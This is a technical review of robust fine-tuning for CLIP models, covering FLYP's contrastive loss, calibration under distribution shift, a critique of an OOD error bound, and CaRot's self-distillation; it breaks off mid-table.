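| Change to FLYP | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, with both encoders trained and class prompts as the classifier | Much worse on ImageNet; 2 points lower ID and 0.6 lower OOD on iWildCam |
| Text encoder frozen | Worse on ImageNet; 2.5 points lower ID and 1.3 lower OOD on iWildCam |
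| Cross-entropy added to the contrastive loss | Worse once combined with weight averaging |
| One template instead of 80 | No change on ImageNet |
| Smaller batches | Similar ID accuracy; slightly lower OOD accuracy on ImageNet |

The lack of a new classifier cannot alone explain FLYP's gains. The cross-entropy version in the table also has no separate classifier, but it did worse than FLYP. Standard fine-tuning started from the text vectors of the class names, so it did not have to learn a classifier from random weights either.

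Updating the text encoder helps, because freezing it lowered the scores. But it is not enough on its own, since the cross-entropy version also updated the encoder and still scored lower than FLYP. The OOD differences on iWildCam are weak evidence for either point, because FLYP's OOD score there has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.2 points.

The remaining explanation is that the fine-tuning loss matches the pretraining loss. Goyal and colleagues favor this explanation, though they call the effect poorly understood. They reached it by elimination, and their comparison with cross-entropy changes more than whether the losses match. With one caption template, FLYP's image-to-text loss is, apart from a constant, cross-entropy over the classes in the batch, with each class weighted by its number of images. So FLYP differs from the cross-entropy version by adding a text-to-image loss, using only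 the random subset of classes in each batch, and weighting those classes.

The weights could matter on iWildCam, where some species appear far more often than others. During training, a common species has many captions in each batch, but at test time every species has one prompt. The similarities therefore do not have to encode how common a species is, which helps with rare species and raises macro F1. That advantage would be unrelated to pretraining, and it could make the probabilities less accurate on data where common species are more likely.

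Two papers from 2026 suggest that reusing the pretraining loss is not enough to protect a model. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with a contrastive loss on 12 million captioned web images. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped sharply in the first epoch. They found the same kind of drop when they fine-tuned on the pretraining data, so new data cannot be the only cause.

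Mehta and colleagues attribute the drop to the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients but has no reliable values for them at the start. To avoid this, they let the averages settle before changing any weights. FLYP presumably has the same problem, but it trains on ImageNet labels, and what it learns from them could hide an early drop.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which has almost the same title as FLYP's paper, is about adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. Fine-tuning on adversarial ImageNet images with FLYP's loss and label captions improved neither robustness nor accuracy on unaltered images. Fine-tuning on adversarial web images with their original text made the model significantly more robust than earlier methods did. In that setting, captions like those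 used in pretraining seem to matter as well as the loss.

FLYP can also make the model worse at using prompts, even though it keeps the text encoder. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with FLYP and tested it on Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds. The fine-tuned model was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the mismatched pictures, such as water birds on land, evidently because it relied more on the background. Their method, StarFT, adds captions that mention irrelevant features, such as "in the mountains", and keeps the model's responses to these captions close to zero-shot CLIP's.

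### The loss as a low-rank approximation

In *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023) analyzed mathematically what the contrastive loss learns when the encoders are simplified to be linear. These encoders multiply image features $h_i$ by a matrix $G_1$ and text features $z_i$ by a matrix $G_2$. Oh and colleagues applied their result to the last layer of each CLIP encoder, which is a matrix of this kind.

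The account centers on the cross-covariance matrix, which records how strongly each image feature varies together with each text feature. If the loss is linear in the similarities, this is the ordinary matrix

$$S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}.$$

A singular value decomposition splits $S$ into pairs of directions, one among the image features ($u_j$) and one among the text features ($v_j$), each with a strength $c_j$. Nakada and colleagues add a penalty, $\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert G_1^{\top}G_2\rVert_F^2$, which keeps the matrices from growing without limit. The best encoders with $r$ output numbers then keep the $r$ strongest pairs:

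$$G_1^{\top}G_2=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{j=1}^{r}c_j\,u_jv_j^{\top}.$$

This is a low-rank approximation of $S$. If $S$ has two pairs of directions with strengths 3 and 1, and $r$ is 1, the encoders keep the pair with strength 3 and lose the other.

For CLIP's actual loss, the matrix is weighted. Matched pairs add to it, and mismatched pairs subtract from it with a weight equal to the average of their row and column probabilities. In the batch of three, the goldfish photo and the tench caption have a weight of 0.19, while every mismatched pair involving the teapot has a weight near zero.

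The linear case shows how fine-tuning can differ from pretraining even when the loss is the same. FLYP's captions contain only the class name and a random template, so they carry no information about how images differ within a class. The matrix $S$ then depends, apart from random noise, only on the average image of each class, and doesn't capture differences such as those between a photo and a drawing of a goldfish. Web captions often mention such differences, so pretraining encourages the model to keep them.

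The account leaves out much of what happens in real fine-tuning. CLIP's encoders are deep networks, and training changes the features that enter the last layer. CLIP also rescales its vectors to length one, which Nakada and colleagues do not do, and FLYP's loss lacks their penalty. The weights in the matrix change whenever the encoders do, so for CLIP's loss the result describes the direction of a single gradient step. Oh and colleagues write it as an equality between the final solutions, which is stronger than what Nakada and colleagues proved for this loss.

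For calibration, the account's most important omission is the size of the logits. Halving $\rho$ doubles every similarity in the solution without changing the directions, which has the same effect as doubling the logit scale. The account can therefore explain which features the model keeps, but not how confident it becomes.

### What the change of loss does to calibration

Goyal and colleagues evaluated FLYP by accuracy and F1. Oh and colleagues added calibration. On ViT-B/16, replacing cross-entropy with the contrastive loss raised mean OOD accuracy from 57.50% to 59.40% and lowered mean OOD ECE from 0.2186 to 0.1836. Zero-shot CLIP's OOD ECE was 0.0736, so the contrastive version's was still about two and a half times as high. The change had the same direction on the other two encoders:

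| Encoder | Change in OOD accuracy (points) | Change in OOD ECE | OOD ECE with contrastive loss | Multiple of zero-shot OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.7 | −0.068 | 0.2127 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.9 | −0.035 | 0.1836 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | +5.5 or +7.3 | −0.057 or −0.105 | 0.1470 | 2.1 |

The two values for ViT-L/14 reflect the conflicting row labels described earlier.

On ViT-B/16, ECE fell and accuracy rose on all five shifted sets, but almost half of the total accuracy gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 44.01% to 48.52%. On ordinary ImageNet photos, ECE fell from 0.0884 to 0.0635, close to the zero-shot value of 0.0570.

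Much of the improvement in OOD ECE comes from higher accuracy. If overconfidence accounts for the whole ECE, mean OOD confidence was about 0.794 after standard fine-tuning and 0.778 after contrastive fine-tuning. Confidence was therefore 0.016 lower with contrastive fine-tuning, while accuracy was 0.019 higher. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence was at most 0.658, so the contrastively fine-tuned model was still much more confident than zero-shot CLIP but only one point more accurate.

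This is what we would expect from the margin argument, because the contrastive loss is also a cross-entropy, computed over a batch. Its similarities cannot exceed 1, but at a scale of 100 that limit barely constrains confidence. In a two-class case, widening the gap between the similarities from 0.05 to 0.10 raises confidence from 0.993 to 0.99995.

The two versions also differed in more than the loss. Both trained for ten epochs with batches of 512, but standard fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00003 and contrastive fine-tuning used 0.00001. A lower rate usually keeps the weights closer to the pretrained ones, which could itself limit overconfidence. The contrastive version also dropped the linear classifier, trained the text encoder and used random templates. Oh and colleagues did not separate the loss's effect on ECE from the effects of these other changes.

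The accuracy gain also depends on how well the baseline, standard fine-tuning, performs. Goyal and colleagues, who searched for good learning rates and stopped training early, found an OOD gain of 5.4 points on ViT-B/16, while Oh and colleagues found a gain of 1.9 points. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which had an OOD accuracy of 54.8% in the first paper and 57.5% in the second.

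A contrastive loss is not necessary for better calibration either. LP-FT and Lipsum-FT both use cross-entropy, and on ViT-B/16 both had a lower OOD ECE than FLYP. On ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, however, FLYP had a lower OOD ECE than LP-FT.

### A "re-calibrated" loss that does not measure calibration

Researchers still build on FLYP. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts from FLYP's loss, and CaRot and *TRACER* (2026) combine contrastive fine-tuning with self-distillation.

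Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, change the loss itself. (They are a different group from the one behind CaRot.) Their method counts every caption of the right class as correct. It also trains on altered copies of the images, with words in the captions that describe each alteration. "Re-calibrated" refers to the strength of the training signal. When several captions are correct, each gets only a share of the target probability, and an extra term compensates for this. For image $i$, with correct captions $P(i)$, incorrect captions $N(i)$, logits $\ell_{ik}$ and softmax probabilities $p_{ik}$, the image-to-text loss is

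$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{k\in P(i)}\log p_{ik}-\log\psi_i,\qquad \psi_i=\frac{\sum_{k\in P(i)}\exp(\ell_{ik})}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(\ell_{ik})}.$$

They report accuracy on ImageNet and macro F1 on iWildCam under distribution shift. They report no ECE, Brier score or other measure of calibration. On ImageNet, ViT-B/16 reached an ID accuracy of 83.3%, and its OOD accuracy was 0.9 points above that of the best earlier method they compared. On iWildCam, they give ID scores of 51.3 for the new method and 50.1 for FLYP, but Goyal and colleagues had reported 52.2 for FLYP.

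One of their tests seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues on collisions. With ViT-B/32, counting all same-class captions as correct raised ID accuracy from 73.7% to 78.4% and mean OOD accuracy from 46.4% to 51.0%. But this test included the altered images and their captions. An image and its altered copy always belong to the same class, so every image had a collision, and the captions were often worded differently. With identical captions, the two losses would be equal, as explained above. The test therefore shows that collisions can seriously reduce accuracy when captions differ, but not that they did so in the original FLYP.

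The extra term could even make overconfidence worse. Take the two-class model from the margin argument, with margin $m$ and accuracy $a$. For a correct prediction, $-\log\psi_i$ equals $-m$, and for a wrong one it equals $m$. Adding this to cross-entropy and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}=3a-1.$$

At 60% accuracy, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.8, whereas cross-entropy alone is lowest at 0.6. Above an accuracy of two-thirds, the equation has no solution and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so only the limits on similarity and logit scale bound the margin. Real training has many classes and varying margins, so this calculation does not show how large the effect would be on ImageNet.

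## Can one bound cover both accuracy and calibration on unseen data?

Contrastive fine-tuning alone left CLIP's ECE on shifted images at more than twice the zero-shot value. To decide what to add to the loss, Oh and colleagues looked for quantities measurable on ID data that limit how badly a model can do on OOD data. They derived an upper bound meant to cover both calibration and classification errors. It suggests improving ID calibration during training and reducing how much the image features duplicate one another.

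### The theorem

The theorem is about a problem with two classes, labelled 0 and 1. A predictor $h$ takes $d$ features of an image, $x[1],\dots,x[d]$, and outputs a probability that the label $y$ is 1. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the features are the 512 numbers that the image encoder produces. The error of $h$ on a domain $D$ (either ID or OOD) is

$$\varepsilon_D(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[(h(x)-h_0(x))^2\bigr],$$

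where $h_0$ is a reference predictor with the lowest possible calibration error. Oh and colleagues call $\varepsilon_D(h)$ the calibration error of $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ ID samples,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h)+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}+\Delta+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_h\log(N/d_h)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

The terms on the right are:

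- **ID error**, $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h)$, measured on the $N$ samples.
- **The singular-value term**, $d/\sigma_{\min}$. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ID features, after rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. It is close to zero when some feature is almost a weighted sum of the others.
- **The best joint error**, $\Delta$, which is the lowest sum of ID and OOD error that any single predictor in the class under study can reach.
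- **The sampling term**, which shrinks as $N$ grows and increases with the pseudo-dimension $d_h$, a measure of how flexible the class of predictors is.

According to the theorem, the same right-hand side also limits

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\bigl[(h(x)-y)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\bigl[c(x)^2\bigr]-1.$$

The first part is the classification error, measured as a Brier score. In the second part, $c(x)$ is the true share of 1s among all images to which the predictor gives the same probability as $x$. Oh et al. call $\mathbb{E}[c(x)^2]$ sharpness. For a given share of 1s in the data, sharpness is higher when the predictor separates the two classes better.

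### From ID error to OOD error

The proof begins with an argument from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one distribution and then face another. Let $h^*$ be the predictor that reaches the best joint error, and let $\varepsilon_D(h,h')$ be the mean squared difference between two predictors. If $h$ and $h^*$ both do well on ID data, they must give similar answers there. They may still disagree on OOD data. The discrepancy, $\text{sd}$, is the largest amount by which the mean squared difference between any two predictors in the class can change from one domain to the other. Oh and colleagues then argue:

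$$\begin{aligned}\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h)&\le\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*)+\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h,h^*)\\&\le\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h^*)+\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h,h^*)+\text{sd}\\&\le\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h)+\text{sd}+\Delta.\end{aligned}$$

The top and bottom lines rely on the triangle inequality, which squared error does not satisfy. Under this inequality, the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. Suppose three predictors output 0, 0.5 and 1 on every image. The squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, but the squared differences from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Oh and colleagues adapted the argument from earlier work that used absolute error, which does satisfy the inequality, and they do not mention the problem.

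It can be repaired. Since $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$, the same steps give

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h)\le 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h)+2\,\text{sd}+4\Delta.$$

The bound keeps its shape, but its constants are two to four times as large.

### What the Brier decomposition adds

To bring in classification error, Oh and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the Brier score. For a single probability and labels 0 and 1, it is

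$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(h-c)^2]+\mathbb{E}[y]-\mathbb{E}[c^2].$$

The first term on the right is the usual calibration error with the gaps squared. Suppose a predictor gives half of the images a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.2, and the true shares of 1s are 0.7 and 0.2. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The overall share of 1s is 0.45 and the sharpness is 0.265, so the Brier score is 0.02 + 0.45 − 0.265 = 0.205.

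Oh and colleagues use 1 instead of $\mathbb{E}[y]$, and using 1 would give 0.755 in this example. The 1 is from the version of the score that sums both the squared errors and the sharpness over the two classes. The slip is harmless because it only makes the left-hand side of their classification inequality smaller.

More seriously, the classification inequality contains no new information, because by the decomposition its left-hand side is the OOD calibration error minus a constant. If half the labels are 1s, a predictor that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, a sharpness of 0.25 and no calibration error. This predictor minimizes the left-hand side but is no more accurate than a coin toss. The theorem limits the sum of classification error and sharpness, which a model can keep low without separating the classes.

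The choice of reference predictor matters here too. The always-0.5 predictor is perfectly calibrated, so it could itself serve as $h_0$, and the definition doesn't rule this out. A more sensible reference is the true probability $p(x)=P(y=1\mid x)$, which stays the same in both domains under covariate shift. With this choice,

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2]=\varepsilon_D(h)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)],$$

where the last term is label noise that no predictor can remove. A limit on $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h)$ then does cover both accuracy and calibration, since it covers every avoidable part of the Brier score.

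But the ID error on the right-hand side is then the avoidable part of the ID Brier score, not ID calibration error. If the true label of every image is certain, the always-0.5 predictor has an $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$ of 0.25 but an ECE of zero, so a low ID ECE doesn't guarantee that this term is low. On this reading, a developer who wants to lower the bound should improve the ID Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

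### Replacing the discrepancy with a singular value

Measuring the discrepancy requires OOD data, which developers often lack. Oh and colleagues replace the discrepancy with a quantity that depends only on ID data, using a result from Dong and Ma's *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (2022).

Dong and Ma start from the fact that even a two-layer neural network has no guarantees outside the range of its training data unless one makes assumptions about the shift. Earlier work often assumed a bounded density ratio. *Engression* (2023), a paper on extrapolation in regression, points out that this implies the test data lie within the range of the training data. Dong and Ma allow new combinations of feature values, as long as each feature taken alone is distributed much as before. They also require the model to be additive, meaning a sum of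 functions that each depend on one feature or a small group of features.

In the form that Oh and colleagues use, the result is

$$\sup_{h,h'}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(h-h')^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[(h-h')^2]}\le\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

An example with two features shows why it holds. Suppose one describes an object's outline and the other its texture, both have variance 1, and their correlation in photos is 0.9. The singular values of the covariance matrix are 1.9 and 0.1, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is 2/0.1 = 20. Suppose one predictor uses only the outline and another uses only the texture, each with the same weight. Apart from that weight, which cancels in the ratio, their mean squared difference on photos is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so photos provide little training signal to distinguish them.

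If the two features are uncorrelated in the OOD images, the mean squared difference rises to 2, ten times the ID value. If their correlation is −1, it rises to 4, twenty times the ID value and equal to the limit. A small $\sigma_{\min}$ thus means that many predictors fit the ID data about equally well, and that some of them may fail when features that occurred together in the ID data no longer do.

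For the general case, write the difference between two additive predictors as a sum of functions $g_i$, each of one feature and with mean zero. (A constant difference between the predictors only brings the ratio closer to 1.) Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i g_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le d\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[g_i^2]=d\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[g_i^2]\le\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i g_i\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

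The left inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The equality holds because each feature has the same distribution in both domains. The right inequality is a theorem from *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models* (Guo and Zhang, 2019). The theorem requires every pair of ID features to be jointly Gaussian.

Guo and Zhang prove that a matrix of ordinary correlations can control arbitrary functions of the features. They split each function into Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. For two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, the parts of degree $m$ have correlation $\rho^m$, and parts of different degrees are uncorrelated. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, for instance, their squares have a correlation of only 0.81. Nonlinear functions of the features are therefore less correlated than linear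 ones, which makes the linear case the worst case.

### Why the bound is numerically empty

Dong and Ma's result bounds a ratio, but the discrepancy is a difference. Oh and colleagues connect the two using the fact that predictions lie between 0 and 1. If the mean squared difference is $A$ on OOD data and $B$ on ID data, then $B$ is at most 1, so $A-B\le A\le A/B$. They also assume that OOD error always exceeds ID error.

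This step is valid but loses all the benefit of the ratio. Both $A$ and $B$ are between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy is at most 1. The term that replaces it is much larger. After the rescaling, every feature has variance 1, so the $d$ singular values of the covariance matrix sum to $d$ and average 1. The smallest can't exceed the average, so $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$.

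For ViT-B/16, the right-hand side is therefore at least 512. The left-hand side is a mean squared difference between probabilities, so it is at most 1. The inequality thus holds for every model, however inaccurate or overconfident, even without the theorem's assumptions. Raising $\sigma_{\min}$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the singular-value term from 51,200 to 5,120, which is still too large to rule out any OOD error.

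Oh and colleagues concede that the bound "seems quite loose given the high dimensionality" of modern machine learning, and they rest their case on the experiments instead. They also list conditions under which the two sides would be equal. One of these is that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h,h^*)=\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h,h^*)^2}{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h,h^*)-1}.$$

No pair of predictors that differ on ID data can meet this condition. If the ID difference is between 0 and 1, the denominator is negative, but a mean squared difference cannot be negative. The gap between the two sides therefore comes from the proof itself and would remain even with perfect features and unlimited data.

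### How realistic are the assumptions?

The bound holds even without its assumptions, but the argument about features becoming less correlated is a good reason to raise $\sigma_{\min}$ only if those assumptions roughly hold for CLIP.

The bound requires **matching marginals**, meaning that each feature has the same distribution in ID and OOD images and only the combinations of features change. Oh and colleagues argue that the marginals overlap because $x$ is the output of the encoder's last layer, but overlapping is a weaker condition than matching. For example, a feature that responds to color would probably have quite different distributions on photos and on black-and-white sketches. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that how much the combinations change depends on the test set, with a lot of overlap between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and little between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

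**Additive predictors.** A linear classifier's logits meet this condition because they are weighted sums of the features, but the theorem is about probabilities, and converting logits to probabilities breaks the additive form. Oh and colleagues write that a linear classifier naturally meets the condition, which is true only of its logits. Suppose the logit is $x[1]+x[2]$. When $x[1]$ is 0, raising $x[2]$ from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. When $x[1]$ is 2, the same change raises it from 0.88 to 0.98. In an additive model, the two increases would be equal. CLIP's softmax over 1,000 classes breaks the additive form in the same way.

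**Pairwise Gaussian features.** Oh and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't guarantee this property in general. They cite research showing that the outputs of infinitely wide networks are Gaussian processes, and suggest that the assumption becomes more realistic as models grow. But those results apply to networks with random weights, whose outputs for a fixed set of images are jointly Gaussian across random draws of the weights. The theorem needs the features of one trained network to be Gaussian across images. Widening the output layer would also increase $d$, which weakens the bound.

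Guo and Zhang's theorem offers a better way to relax this assumption, because it also covers features that are arbitrary functions of hidden Gaussian variables. The features themselves don't have to be Gaussian, but a developer would have to estimate $\sigma_{\min}$ for the hidden variables.

The sampling term applies to a class of predictors chosen before seeing the $N$ samples. But fine-tuning uses the training images to change the encoder, which changes the features the predictors use. Measuring the ID terms on separate test images avoids part of this problem.

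Dong and Ma call their assumptions about the shift and the models "stylized" and present the result as a first step beyond linear models and bounded density ratios. The theorem for CLIP makes the same assumptions about features that nobody designed to satisfy them.

### The synthetic experiment

Before turning to CLIP, Oh and colleagues tested their reasoning on artificial data. They generated examples with 1,000 Gaussian features and two classes, and flipped 15% of the labels at random. In the training data, 800 features correlated with the label and the other 200 were noise. They built the OOD set from the ID test set by shifting the means of 400 of the informative features and halving the scale of the other 400.

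They then trained 111 three-layer networks under four settings, varying the strength of the added terms:

- the ordinary loss alone;
- an orthogonality penalty on the last weight matrix, meant to raise $\sigma_{\min}$;
- self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the soft predictions of an earlier network, meant to improve calibration;
- both of these together.

Across the 111 networks, they found that a combined score of $1/\sigma_{\min}$ and ID ECE correlated strongly with both squared error and ECE on the OOD set. The best results for each setting, averaged over three runs, were:

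| Added to the loss | ID $\sigma_{\min}$ | ID ECE | OOD squared error | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.09 | 0.1666 | 0.2581 | 0.2477 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 4.96 | 0.1528 | 0.1932 | 0.1781 |
| Self-distillation | 3.14 | 0.1308 | 0.2170 | 0.1720 |
| Both | 6.60 | 0.1391 | 0.1877 | 0.1596 |

The improvements are large. With 15% of the labels flipped, even an ideal predictor would have a squared error of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The ordinary networks' error was 0.131 above this minimum, while the error of the networks with both terms was only 0.060 above it. The ordinary networks did slightly worse on OOD data than a predictor that always answers 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25.

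All four values of $\sigma_{\min}$ are above 1, which is impossible for the quantity in the theorem, so they must be on another scale. They may not have been divided by the number of samples, since Oh and colleagues omit that division when they write the covariance matrix in their analysis of CLIP's features. If so, with 1,000 test samples, for example, the highest value would be 0.0066 on the theorem's scale. The comparison between settings would still hold as long as every network had the same number of test samples.

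The correlation across the 111 networks tests whether $1/\sigma_{\min}$ and ID ECE together predict OOD error. It does not test the inequality itself, which holds for any network. Oh and colleagues standardized the two quantities across the networks and then averaged them, which gives both the same weight. In the theorem, however, the singular-value term is at least $d$, so differences in ID error of a few hundredths would barely change the bound.

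The evidence does not settle how much $\sigma_{\min}$ and ID ECE each contribute. The orthogonality penalty more than doubled $\sigma_{\min}$ and self-distillation raised it by half, but both also lowered ID ECE. A network that is overconfident on ID data is likely to be overconfident on OOD data as well, so ID ECE might account for much of the correlation with OOD ECE. Reporting the correlation for each quantity separately would have helped. However, adding the penalty to self-distillation made ID ECE slightly worse, from 0.1308 to 0.1391, and yet both OOD errors fell. Something other than ID calibration must have improved, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is a plausible candidate.

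The artificial shift also breaks the theorem's conditions. Moving the means and halving the scales changes the distribution of individual input features, whereas the theorem allows only their combinations to change. Because the labels stay the same while the features move, the same feature values no longer imply the same label probabilities, so this is not pure covariate shift either. The results therefore support the two training terms in a setting the theory does not describe.

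### A guide to what to regularize

The ratio is more useful if it multiplies the ID error instead of standing in for the discrepancy. The square root of a mean squared difference does obey the triangle inequality. If some predictor in the class matches the true probabilities in both domains, so that $\Delta$ is zero, the result is simply

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h)\le\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h).$$

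This version of the bound is informative only for a very good model. With 512 features and the best possible $\sigma_{\min}$ of 1, the right-hand side falls below 1 once $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$ is below 1/512, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 4 percentage points between predicted and true probabilities. If the OOD features are also pairwise Gaussian, Guo and Zhang's theorem tightens the bound further by replacing $d$ with the largest singular value of the OOD covariance matrix. That value can be far below 512, but measuring it requires OOD images.

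In this form, the two goals depend on each other. A given ID error can grow more under shift when the features duplicate one another more, and this duplication matters less when the ID error is smaller. This is a reasonable motive for a training method that works on both goals.

However, raising $\sigma_{\min}$ is not useful in itself. An encoder that outputs 512 independent random numbers would have a $\sigma_{\min}$ of 1, the best possible value, but its features would be useless for classification. The bound would reflect this through a larger $\Delta$, which Oh and colleagues count among the irreducible terms even though it changes whenever fine-tuning changes the features. A penalty that spreads the features out could raise $\Delta$ by more than it lowers the other terms, and a developer without OOD labels could not tell.

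Improving ID calibration alone is not enough either. On ViT-B/16, LP-FT and Lipsum-FT improved it but made OOD calibration worse. Under the theorem, the remaining terms would explain this, but Oh and colleagues don't report $\sigma_{\min}$ for these models, and nobody can compute $\Delta$ from ID data.

The theorem can suggest which quantities to regularize, but experiments are needed to show whether regularizing them helps. The results may differ between CLIP and a small network on artificial data. For example, CaRot combines self-distillation with an orthogonality penalty, and the penalty changed its ImageNet results very little.

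## How does CaRot work, and which of its parts matters?

CaRot (calibrated robust fine-tuning) adds two terms to the FLYP loss. An orthogonality penalty is meant to raise the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$, and self-distillation is meant to improve calibration. In the experiments, self-distillation accounts for almost all of the improvement.

### The algorithm

Oh and colleagues minimize

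$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}+1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is FLYP's contrastive loss.

The orthogonality penalty applies to the last layer of the image encoder, the visual projection matrix $W_v$. In ViT-B/16, this matrix turns 768 internal features into the 512 numbers that CLIP compares with the text vector. The penalty is

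$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}=\lVert W_v^{\top}W_v-I\rVert_F,$$

the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W_v^{\top}W_v-I$. It is zero when the columns of $W_v$ all have length one and are at right angles to each other.

Self-distillation uses two copies of CLIP. The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a slowly changing average of the student's past weights. For image $i$ in a batch, let $q_i^I$ be the student's probabilities over all the captions in the batch. For caption $i$, let $q_i^T$ be its probabilities over all the images. With a tilde for the teacher's probabilities, the loss is

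$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\text{KL}(\tilde q_i^I\,\|\,q_i^I)+\text{KL}(\tilde q_i^T\,\|\,q_i^T)\Bigr],\qquad \text{KL}(\tilde q\,\|\,q)=\sum_j\tilde q_j\log\frac{\tilde q_j}{q_j}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 512 labelled images and give each a caption with a random template, as in FLYP.
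2. Compute the similarity of every image with every caption, once with the student and once with the teacher.
3. Compute the loss and update both of the student's encoders. The teacher gets no gradient.
4. After every 500 steps, move the teacher's weights $\psi$ towards the student's weights $\theta$: $\psi\leftarrow\alpha\psi+(1-\alpha)\theta$.

The teacher starts as a copy of the pretrained model. The momentum $\alpha$ rises linearly during the first fifth of training and then stays at 0.9, so each later update keeps 90% of the old teacher. The starting value of $\alpha$ is unclear because Oh and colleagues write that they increased it "by 0.05", which could mean a total rise from 0.85 or a rise of 0.05 per update from about 0.4. The teacher changes only about 50 times over ten epochs, which take about 25,000 steps.

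The other settings are the same as FLYP's. The teacher adds a second model in memory and a second forward pass at each training step. Prediction uses only the student, so it takes no more memory or compute than with FLYP.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence strongly affects how much it penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the teacher gives two captions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. CaRot's divergence is then 0.88, and it grows without limit as the student approaches certainty. With the order reversed, the divergence is 0.22 and can't exceed 0.223, however certain the student becomes of the first caption, so it does little to stop overconfidence.

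Cheng and colleagues had already used a reversed version in 2021 to pretrain vision-language models with less data, and reviewers of CaRot questioned how new the method was. *General Response*, the CaRot developers' replies to these reviewers, reports an OOD ECE of 0.1558 for the reversed loss, 0.0916 for an early version of CaRot and 0.1831 for FLYP. A different distillation strength might have narrowed the gap between the reversed loss and CaRot, but the ranking agrees with the calculation above.

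### A dog, a wolf and an aeroplane

Oh and colleagues explain self-distillation as a form of label smoothing that depends on the image. Ordinary label smoothing mixes the hard label, which is 1 for the correct caption and 0 for the rest, with equal probabilities for all captions, in fixed proportions. They reason that a dog is harder to tell from a wolf than from an aeroplane, so a calibrated model should be less confident when a wolf is among the options.

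Suppose a batch holds captioned photos of a dog, a wolf and an aeroplane. The teacher computes similarities of 0.29, 0.28 and 0.18 between the dog photo and the three captions. At scale 100, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00001. For the aeroplane photo, the similarities are 0.30 with its own caption and 0.18 with each of the others, so the correct caption gets a probability of 0.99999.

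CaRot uses both the hard label and the teacher's probabilities, with loss weights of 1 and 1.5. If the code sums both losses over the batch in the same way, their total is, apart from a constant, 2.5 times the cross-entropy against a single target made of 40% hard label and 60% teacher probabilities.

| Target | Dog photo, dog caption | Dog photo, wolf caption | Dog photo, aeroplane caption | Aeroplane photo, aeroplane caption |
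|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
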